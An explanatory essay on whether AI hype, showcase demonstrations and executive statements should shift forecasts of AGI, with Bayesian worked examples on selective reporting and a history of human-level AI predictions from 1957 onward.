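# How much hype and demonstrations should move forecasts of AGI

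## The sceptics' argument and what it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all mental work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities for several dates, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2060, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

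Near-term sceptics think that AGI is unlikely within roughly the next ten years, though many of them expect it later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best known of them, presumes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, will come eventually. Many sceptics also argue that impressive demonstrations, bold company statements and heavy investment are poor guides to the date of AGI, since these would appear whether AGI were five years away or fifty.

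### Why a forecast needs its own definition

People who argue about AGI timelines often mean different things by AGI. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites two very different definitions. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". A leaked agreement between OpenAI and its backer Microsoft instead defines it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

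Either condition could be met without the other. A company might earn $100 billion from coding tools and advertising while its models still failed at most jobs. Or several companies might build systems that pass the charter's test but undercut one another on price and never earn that much. The charter's test is also ambiguous, because nobody has fixed how much work counts as "most", and a literal reading would require capable robots, since a lot of economically valuable work is physical.

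If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 and another gives 20%, they may still agree about everything that will happen, because the first may define AGI by the profit test and the second by the charter. A forecast therefore has to include a definition of AGI, preferably one that an outsider could check when the date comes.

### Demonstrations, statements and money

A demonstration is a single display of an AI ability, chosen by the presenter. The most striking recent case came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude.

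Company statements are claims by executives and staff about what AI can do or soon will. Masayoshi Son, head of the investment group SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon". In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world was already in "the Singularity", a term for runaway technological change. Bender and Hanna criticised the claim in detail on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, in the episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026).

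Investor enthusiasm means share prices, private valuations and spending on data centres. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public.

These signals are not independent. Son made his prediction at the press conference announcing Stargate, an AI infrastructure project his own firm was helping to launch. Demonstrations also attract investment, which pays for more demonstrations. A forecaster who counts a showcase, the chief executive's comment on it and the jump in valuation separately is probably counting the same evidence three times.

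### The argument in four premises

No single sceptic states the whole argument in this form, but its parts recur across their writing:

1. The people who produce these signals gain from them.
2. The signals are selected: the public sees striking successes far more often than failures.
3. The signals would appear whether AGI were near or far.
4. Similar signals have misled people before.

So a forecaster who sees more of them should change the forecast little, or not at all.

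The motive in the first premise has been present since the field began. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal that he wrote with three colleagues in 1955. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was a marketing term even then, used to group unrelated projects and appeal to a funder. Marcus, in *A very very brief history of AI so far*, jokes that the early hubris was good because it "raised a ton of money". Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that industry hype matters because it concentrates money and power in the industry, and that correcting the hype's factual errors would miss the point.

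Marcus extends the premise even to warnings of catastrophe. Each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone, he writes, venture capitalists put in billions more. In the same essay he grants that at least some of these people mean it, citing Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Sincerity answers the charge of lying, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is close than it may seem. People who believe AGI is close are the most likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and they would go on believing it there even if they were wrong.

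Selection can happen after the company has published its results. In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos a copy of the Firefox browser with critical defences removed and told it to turn flaws into working attacks. Mythos succeeded fully 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for an earlier model, and enthusiasts repeated the 72%. But nearly all of those successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had already fixed, and the rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic took those bugs out.

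Gebru and Bender (2026) make a broader complaint of the same kind in *Don't Be Fooled by This Summer of AI Hype*. They argue that experts who looked into the summer's hacking incidents found poor security, and that the summer's mathematical results were less new than they had seemed. Their article came out in September, so it has no bearing on the Riemann proof, which came two months later.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Forecasters would express it as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is far. If the two probabilities are equal, the evidence should not change a forecast of when AGI will arrive, however exciting it is. Motive and selection matter mainly because they are reasons to expect the two probabilities to be close.

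In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks (2026), a roboticist and a founder of iRobot, gives a historical example of how this could be so even for real achievements. Over nearly two centuries, steam power drained mines, then drove factories, locomotives, ocean-going ships and finally electrical turbines. An observer in 1890 would have seen an unbroken run of success, but around 1900 steam stopped being the best answer to new problems, and it never suited aeroplanes. Brooks thinks that today's machine learning may run out in the same way, though he writes that we do not know when.

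But the premise is much more reliable for some signals than for others. A chief executive will be optimistic in nearly any year, whereas no amount of marketing could have made the chatbots of 2023 prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such a proof requires real ability, though it is an open question how much that ability has to do with generality.

Researchers' own recollections support the fourth premise. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and other speech researchers believed natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades while companies raised money on it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, then by 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Similarly, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Decades later, he notes,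 the market leader Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars there.

Machines now hold conversations and cars drive themselves, but both came later than people expected from the early demonstrations. This supports the sceptics' argument, which is about dates, but not the claim that AGI will never arrive.

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that a forecast should stay roughly where it was. Someone who had good independent grounds for a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 should keep that estimate. A sceptic needs further reasons to get from "this is weak evidence" to "AGI is far away".

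### The strong form and the moderate form

The strong form of the argument is that hype and demonstrations should not move forecasts at all. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, come closest to holding it. They do not offer rules for forecasters, but this one follows from their view that AGI is a vague term that refers to no particular technology. If the term refers to nothing definite, there can be no evidence about when AGI will arrive. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, leans the same way in an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), where he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term".

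This objection is strong against a forecast that leaves AGI undefined, but much weaker against one that names a test. The test might be whether a system has made $100 billion, or whether it can do a listed set of jobs as well as the people who now do them. Both are questions of fact that evidence can help answer.

The moderate form of the argument lets forecasts move a little, and only on evidence that outsiders can check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fit it best. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but were nothing like a new species. Their later statements leave room for changing their minds. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity,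 for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that prospect seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will gather evidence on self-improvement, among other things.

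They are also as cautious about disappointing releases as about impressive ones, since a single release of either kind is a poor guide to the coming decades. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them began to favour the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told these users that they might have misunderstood it.

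Marcus belongs with the moderates, despite his tone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and then gives specific reasons not to generalise from it. Brooks is harder to place because he offers no probability, and because the second half of his maxim, that things don't work until they do, is a warning to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts.

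### Different reasons for doubt

Sceptics who agree that hype is weak evidence often agree on little else. Riley (2024) sorted sceptics into groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, and the programmer Willison (2024) counted at least nine of them. Three lines of doubt matter most to a forecaster, because each would take different findings to answer.

Marcus doubts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can become general just by being made larger. He argued in a February 2025 commentary for Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. His interpretation of the Riemann proof follows from this doubt. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have no such checker. Marcus compares the result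 to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. Comparable achievements in fields where no program can verify the answer would be strong evidence against his view.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities are growing fast, but doubt that greater abilities, or higher scores on tests of them, quickly make AI more useful. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly that happens. A higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems) would barely weaken this view, but companies handing whole jobs to AI within months would. Their claim is mainly about AI's effects, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI soon if AGI is defined only by ability.

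Hanna and Bender reject the concept of AGI, so no score or product would settle the matter for them. Some critics find even the moderate position too generous. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label.

### The charge of unequal rigour

In 2026 this dispute broke out among effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many of them expect AGI soon. One critic accused the others of being credulous in three ways. According to the critic, they treated the claims in model releases as fact when they should read them as advertising to customers and investors. They trusted benchmarks that nobody had validated by showing that the scores track the ability being tested, even though the answers leak into training data. They also ignored studies in which models rely on shallow shortcuts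 that fail when a task changes.

The main reply was that the critic applied more rigour to the optimistic case than to the pessimistic one. Companies do not usually advertise by publishing long accounts of their product's dangers and their own mistakes, including mistakes that outsiders could hardly have found. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, had already said that its own tests were becoming too easy. Prominent researchers had been announcing fundamental limits of language models for years, and their record was not great. The critic also never said what evidence would be convincing.

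The charge is fair in some cases. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post from April 2025, lists among its reasons that the stock market does not expect AGI within five years. A sceptic who dismisses investors' enthusiasm as evidence cannot consistently cite their lack of it. Marcus risks a similar inconsistency. He attributes the long boom in AI valuations to psychology, and admits that it lasted far longer than he expected, but he treats the market's calm after the Riemann proof as a sign that investors understood its limits. He has better grounds for citing share prices when he claims that a bubble is bursting, because they are evidence about whether AI companies will make money.

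The same forum post cites the near-zero scores of leading models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Its author added in the comments that a high score would show incremental progress, and that even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. One commenter expected scores to jump within a generation or two of models, and by November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified a score above 95%. The author had said in advance how to interpret a high score, but anyone who forecast a later date because of the near-zero scores has to move that forecast earlier now that models score well.

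Part of the dispute is about the burden of proof. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the burden now falls on those who say AI cannot do some task, because developers have a general method: pay enough people to record themselves doing the work, and train the next model on the recordings. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* had already described the obstacle to any such method, which is that real work contains an enormous number of rare cases, and a system without general abilities needs training for every one. Neither side should assume that models can or cannot learn to handle cases nobody recorded, because researchers can test this.

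## How to calculate how far evidence should move a forecast

Forecasters can put a number on the sceptics' third premise, that the same signals would appear whether AGI were near or far. They use Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence comes in. The rule is simplest with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

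new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds come from the prior, the probability the forecaster gave before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if AGI is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is far. To convert odds back into a probability, the forecaster divides the odds by one plus the odds.

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is "near" (within ten years) rather than "far" (later or never). A company announces that its new system will attempt a hard task once, in public, on a set date. The attempt has a 0.3 probability of success if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is far. If the system succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the odds of "near" rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the forecast rises from 20% to 43%. If it fails, the ratio is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and the forecast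 falls to 16%.

Evidence leaves a forecast unchanged only if its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, meaning the evidence is equally likely whether or not AGI arrives by the forecast date. "This should not move your forecast" is therefore a strong claim. It can be true even of a very surprising result, but only if the result was equally unlikely in both cases.

### One success from twenty attempts

Now suppose that the company makes twenty attempts in private and shows the public one success if it gets any. The public sees the same demonstration as before but learns only that at least one of the twenty attempts worked. If AGI is near, the probability of that is 1 − 0.7²⁰ = 0.9992. If AGI is far, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.8784. The ratio is 0.9992/0.8784 = 1.14, so the probability that AGI is near rises only from 20% to 22%.

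| Attempts | Ratio when the company shows one success | 20% becomes | 20% becomes, if the public learns that all failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 43% | 16% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 34% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.49 | 27% | 2% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1.01 | 20% | under 0.001% |

Companies rarely say how many attempts they made. Suppose that, before seeing the demonstration, the forecaster thought one attempt and twenty attempts were equally likely. The correct answer is then 25%, rather than the midpoint of 43% and 22%, because a company that tried twenty times is much more likely to have a success to show.

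Selection weakens evidence less when successes are rare. If the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, a success on a single announced attempt still has a ratio of 3, but a success picked from twenty attempts now has a ratio of 2.5 and raises a 20% forecast to 39%. Twenty attempts at a task this hard would usually produce no successes if AGI were far away, so the company could not have counted on having one to show.

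A report is evidence of whatever would have led someone to make it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated this in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips before tossing the coin, the probability is 89%. If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, it is 59%. If the speaker lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6%.

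How far the company's success should move the forecast also depends on how the company chooses which results to report. If it published all twenty results and only one was a success, the forecast should fall from 20% to 0.6%, since the forecaster would have expected about six successes if AGI were near and two if it were far. If it published only the success, the forecast could rise slightly.

### How large selection effects are in practice

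Drug trials let us measure selective publication directly, because companies seeking approval in the United States must give the FDA the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials, including those they never publish. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's records with the journals. For the antidepressant vilazodone, the FDA had seven trials on file, two positive and five negative. Only the positive trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who read the journals would have counted two successes in two trials.

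For the four newer antidepressants in the study, journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's verdict, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. For older drugs, they reported only 11% of negative trials that way. The newer drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's complete records, with an average effect of 0.24 on a standard scale, compared with 0.29 in the journals. Selection had exaggerated a real effect, so sceptics need to do more than show that evidence was selected to establish that an effect is absent.

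As a remedy, psychologists have tried registered reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as researchers choosing registered reports for riskier ideas. But a success rate of 96% limits how strong the evidence from any one success can be. Suppose half of the hypotheses were true. Even if the papers supported every true hypothesis, they must also have supported 92% of the false ones, so a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.92, or about 1.09.

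On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

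That difference was due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But when a company publishes the higher score, luck makes its model look better than it is. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Companies usually test versions that differ, which gives them a wider range of scores to choose from.

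People are bad at correcting for selected evidence, even when they know how it was selected. In an experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. They first guessed whether it was above or below 100, and a computer then showed them mainly numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. Someone who guessed "above" might see 110, 130, 130 and 150. The two missing numbers must be below 100 and would average 70, so the best estimate is 110. Many participants averaged only the numbers they saw, which gives 130. A short reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. A forecaster watching a demonstration can give themselves the same reminder by asking how many attempts there were.

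### Why failure can count for more than success

If all twenty attempts failed, and the public knew it, the ratio would be 0.7²⁰/0.9²⁰ = 0.0066, and the forecast would fall from 20% to about 0.2%. The same twenty attempts can therefore raise the forecast by about two percentage points or lower it by almost twenty. The small rise is much more likely than the large fall, so this asymmetry does not bias the forecast against AGI. With a 20% prior, the chance of at least one success is 90.3% and the chance of total failure is 9.7%. Weighting the two possible new forecasts by those chances gives 0.903 × 22.1% + 0.097 × 0.16% = 20%, which equals the prior.

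The balance holds for any evidence. Yudkowsky named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007): the average of the possible new probabilities, each weighted by its chance of coming about, must equal the prior. The mathematics is older than the name, and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, also lists it as the law of total expectation. It follows from splitting the prior according to what might happen:

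P(near) = P(near | success) × P(success) + P(near | failure) × P(failure)

A forecaster can still predict the direction of the next update. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure which candidate won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. This person should be 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident. The 1% chance of dropping to zero offsets that likely small increase, so the expected change is zero.

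A forecaster can therefore consistently treat a steady supply of impressive demonstrations as weak evidence that AGI is near, and a long absence of them as strong evidence that it is far. But evidence can't consistently count in only one direction. If failures would make AGI seem further off, successes have to make it seem nearer, though perhaps only slightly. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who described in 1631 how witch-hunters took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, since witches would pretend to be good. An enthusiast who moves a forecast earlier after each success, but dismisses each failure as a matter of needing a bigger model, is making the same mistake. So is a sceptic who says that successes prove nothing but treats failures as signs of a fundamental limit.

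The 0.2% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but twenty attempts by the same model share its strengths and flaws. If they always succeeded or failed together, twenty failures would be no stronger evidence than one, and the forecast would fall only to 16%. In real cases, the forecast should fall to somewhere between 0.2% and 16%. Silence from a company is weaker evidence than a known failure, because the company may not have tried the task or may be keeping a success secret.

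### Evidence the forecaster already expected

A prior should already include the progress that the forecaster expects. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some date and is 80% sure that next year's models will pass a certain test. Their forecast would rise to 23% if the models passed and fall to 8% if they failed, because the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the original 20%. A pass should raise the forecast by only three points, however good the result looks.

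People often react more strongly than that. Carlsmith writes that he had expected language models to improve quickly, but using the new ones still shook him. He thinks he should have imagined them properly beforehand. He had made a related mistake with numbers. In an earlier report on AI risk, he had put the chance of advanced, agentic AI by 2070 at 65% and the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 5%. Dividing the 5% by the 65%, he saw that he was predicting he would feel about 92% sure that humanity would be fine if such systems arrived. He didn't believe he would feel that sure, so he decided the 5% was too low.

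AGI forecasters can check their forecasts by asking what they would predict after seeing the results they think are likely. Carlsmith argues that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will grow *x*-fold. For example, someone whose forecast is 20% should see at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 40%. Someone who gives AGI within ten years a 1% chance, but thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's models will raise their forecast to 10%, is contradicting themselves. Their forecast should already be at least 3%, which is 30% of 10%.

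This also changes how to interpret a persuasive article or launch video. A blogger at Econlib, an economics site, advises asking whether the case is stronger or weaker than you expected. A company will nearly always present its new model as a leap forward. If the best examples it can find are less impressive than usual, they are evidence that progress is slower than the forecaster thought.

### Ten reports of one event

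When two pieces of evidence are independent (more exactly, when they are independent once one knows whether AGI is near or far), a forecaster can multiply their ratios. When they are not, the ratio for the second piece has to take the first as given:

combined ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B, given A

Suppose ten newspapers report the success that the company picked from its twenty attempts. Once the company has published the video, newspapers will write about it whether AGI is near or far, so each later report has a ratio of about 1 and the forecast should stay at 22%. A reader who instead multiplied the odds by 1.14 for each report would go from 20% to 48%. The error is larger with the announced success. Multiplying the odds by 3 ten times would make the reader more than 99.9% sure that AGI was near, when that one attempt should have taken them to 43%.

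A later report adds evidence if its author did more than repeat the first. A laboratory that runs the same system on fresh tasks produces new evidence about what the system can do. An expert who checks the original result makes it more certain that the success happened. This matters if there was real doubt, but the expert's approval can't justify a larger change in the forecast than the success itself would if it were certain.

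Hype is a problem partly because it consists of many weak signals, which people tend to overrate. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and underrated strong ones. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. People would therefore tend to overreact to the success picked from twenty attempts, which has a ratio of 1.14, and underreact to the announced success, which has a ratio of 3.

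Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock-index options, where people had real money at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was still far off and the day's news was weak evidence about it. Forecasts of AGI are mostly made under these conditions.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a method that forecasters can use to check their own record for overreaction. The forecaster squares each change in the forecast and adds up the squares to get the total movement. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty, on average. A forecast of 20% has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its total movement over its lifetime should be no more than 0.16, on average.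 Going up to 40% after a product launch and back to 20% when the excitement fades produces 0.08 of movement, half of that amount. One such swing may be reasonable, but a forecaster who makes one after every launch is reacting to noise.

### What the strong form would have to assume

The strong form of the sceptics' argument is that hype and demonstrations should not move forecasts at all. This is right if AGI is undefined, because then neither probability in the ratio exists. But once a forecast names a test for AGI, the argument requires every demonstration to be exactly as likely if AGI is far as if it is near.

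The claim that successful demonstrations are no evidence is close enough to true for some of them. With fifty attempts at the task in the main example, the ratio is 1.005, and no forecaster can judge probabilities finely enough for that to matter. But for the claim to hold for every demonstration, including hard tasks and attempts that a company announced in advance, companies would have to be able to produce a success at any task, at any time, however weak their systems were. And if successes have a ratio of exactly 1, so does their absence. Ten years without a single impressive result would then be no reason to think AGI is further away, which few sceptics would accept.

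A speaker's motive doesn't bring the ratio to 1 either. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) points out that a convincing case is usually harder to make for something false, so a paid advocate's success in making one still counts a little. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. He adds that people who already know the arguments on both sides have less reason to suspect an opponent of hiding something.

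Selected evidence can be better than a random sample. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) analyses a judge who sees only the highest of several scores and knows how many there were. If the random errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, the judge decides more accurately with the highest score than with one chosen at random. The highest of twenty such scores is too high by a predictable amount, and it varies only about half as much as a single score. If the errors have a longer upper tail, as exponential ones do, selection makes the judge less accurate. The judge's advantage doesn't carry over to company showcases, where the number of attempts is usually secret and the result is often a plain yes or no. But selection misleads an audience largely because they don't know how it was done, so a company could fix much of the problem by disclosing the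 number of attempts.

Evidence also cannot move a forecast with a prior of zero, because zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still zero. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence because that intelligence comes from a complex system whose future behaviour does not follow the patterns in its past. They conclude that no amount of training data would prepare a machine for the open-ended situations that people handle.

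Even if nobody ever models a whole brain, a machine may not need such a model to do the brain's work. More importantly, a forecaster who finds the argument persuasive still shouldn't adopt a prior of zero, because the argument may contain a mistake. Someone who is 90% sure that it is sound, and who would otherwise have said 20%, has a prior of 2%. The announced success, with its ratio of 3, would raise that to about 6%.

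## What predictions of human-level AI from 1957 to 2016 show

A forecaster who applies Bayes' rule needs a prior, and the history of AI forecasting is an obvious place to look for one. Sceptics often say, with some truth, that experts have claimed since the 1950s that human-level AI (the older name for roughly what people now call AGI) was twenty years away, and have always been wrong. But most people know this history from second-hand accounts, which have spread a quotation that its supposed author denied and a finding that came from a misread spreadsheet.

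### The early predictions in context

In a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many predictions of human-level AI. The most quoted predictions come from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, and the mathematician I. J. Good.

| Year | Who | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer as world chess champion | By 1967 |
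| 1957 | Simon | Machines that handle the full range of human problems | In "a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines able to do any work a man can do | By 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines that surpass people in general intelligence | Perhaps "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016) |
| 1962 | Good | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
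| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond the cleverest person | Probably by 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far beyond the cleverest person | 1984 to 2004 |

Chess took forty years instead of the predicted ten, and every prediction here with a definite date failed. Some were more carefully qualified than their reputation suggests, though. Good's 1959 estimate applied only if someone built such a machine within a hundred years, which he thought likely but not certain. In 1962 he reasoned that evolution took billions of years to get as far as a small lizard and only a million to produce humans, so a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence would be most of the way to a "baby Newton". Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

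Simon's 1960 prediction is the hardest to score. He predicted that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, but just afterwards he wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like AGI in mind. But people can keep a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines are more valuable elsewhere. Simon's statement is therefore a failed forecast of AGI if AGI means machines that can do all human work, but not if it means machines that have actually taken over that work, which he didn't predict.

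### The Life article of 1970

The most striking early prediction appeared in a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) describes a scientist typing an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into one room after another until it found the platform, pushed a ramp against it, drove up and nudged the block off. Darrach then quotes Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, and would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky said he never made this prediction. According to Darrach, other researchers thought it wishful and asked for fifteen years.

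Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that AI researchers felt they were victims of "outright lies". She quotes Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, as saying that his team was switching computers the whole time Darrach was there and never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, says it could barely manage a straight corridor.

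Shakey did attempt the task with the ramp in October 1969, and *1967*, an entry on the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo, has photographs of it. If Raphael is right, Darrach described something the robot had done on another occasion as if he had seen it himself.

It is hard to know what Minsky expected in 1970. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, and what Minsky published in 1967 was certainly optimistic. A forecaster can use the 1967 prediction and leave out the 1970 quotation, because if Darrach invented it, it shows only what made a good story at the time, not how well AI researchers predict. The quotation still circulates. In January 2022, an article on Mind Matters, a website that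 often criticises AI hype, repeated it as fact and remarked that the world was still waiting 52 years later.

### The 1972 survey

Simon, Good and Minsky chose to make their predictions public. One good early source for the views of researchers who didn't is a 1972 poll by Donald Michie, who ran machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh. He polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, after trying out the questionnaire that June at a small conference at Lake Como, according to archival research in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023). One question asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 (percentages are rounded).

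The people Michie polled in 1972 had as much to gain from optimism as Simon and Minsky did, yet fewer than three in ten expected human-level AI within twenty years. Part of the difference may be due to timing, because by 1972 researchers had seen fifteen years of slow progress. The poll therefore can't show that they were this cautious in 1960. Michie wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that forecasts of machine intelligence had no objective basis and that he could only record samples of opinion.

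Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts at the research group AI Impacts, used the poll in *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) to challenge the idea that researchers have said "twenty years" every year since the 1950s. She noted that the median answer was fifty years, which meant 2022, and that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty years have since passed without AGI, so nearly three in five respondents, including the median one, were too optimistic. They may have been more optimistic than their answers show, because the form apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, and someone who thought 35 may have ticked 50. Still, the typical respondent's forecast was much closer than Good's or Simon's.

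*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reported its own study and also included Michie's results. Grace found that the compilers of a later database had apparently entered Michie's poll a second time, under the names of two of the 1973 paper's authors.

### Whether anyone could have known better

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. Only three individual predictions in the collection of forecasts he examined were made between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which were narrow programs for commercial use. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against promising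 too much.

The field had several waves of excitement before 2016, but on Muehlhauser's reading, only the first involved widespread excitement about AGI. Sceptics often say that the field has repeatedly promised AGI, but one failed wave is weak evidence that such waves generally fail.

Muehlhauser also thinks that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject at the time, mostly talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Claude Shannon and John Pierce, two doubters with ties to Bell Labs.

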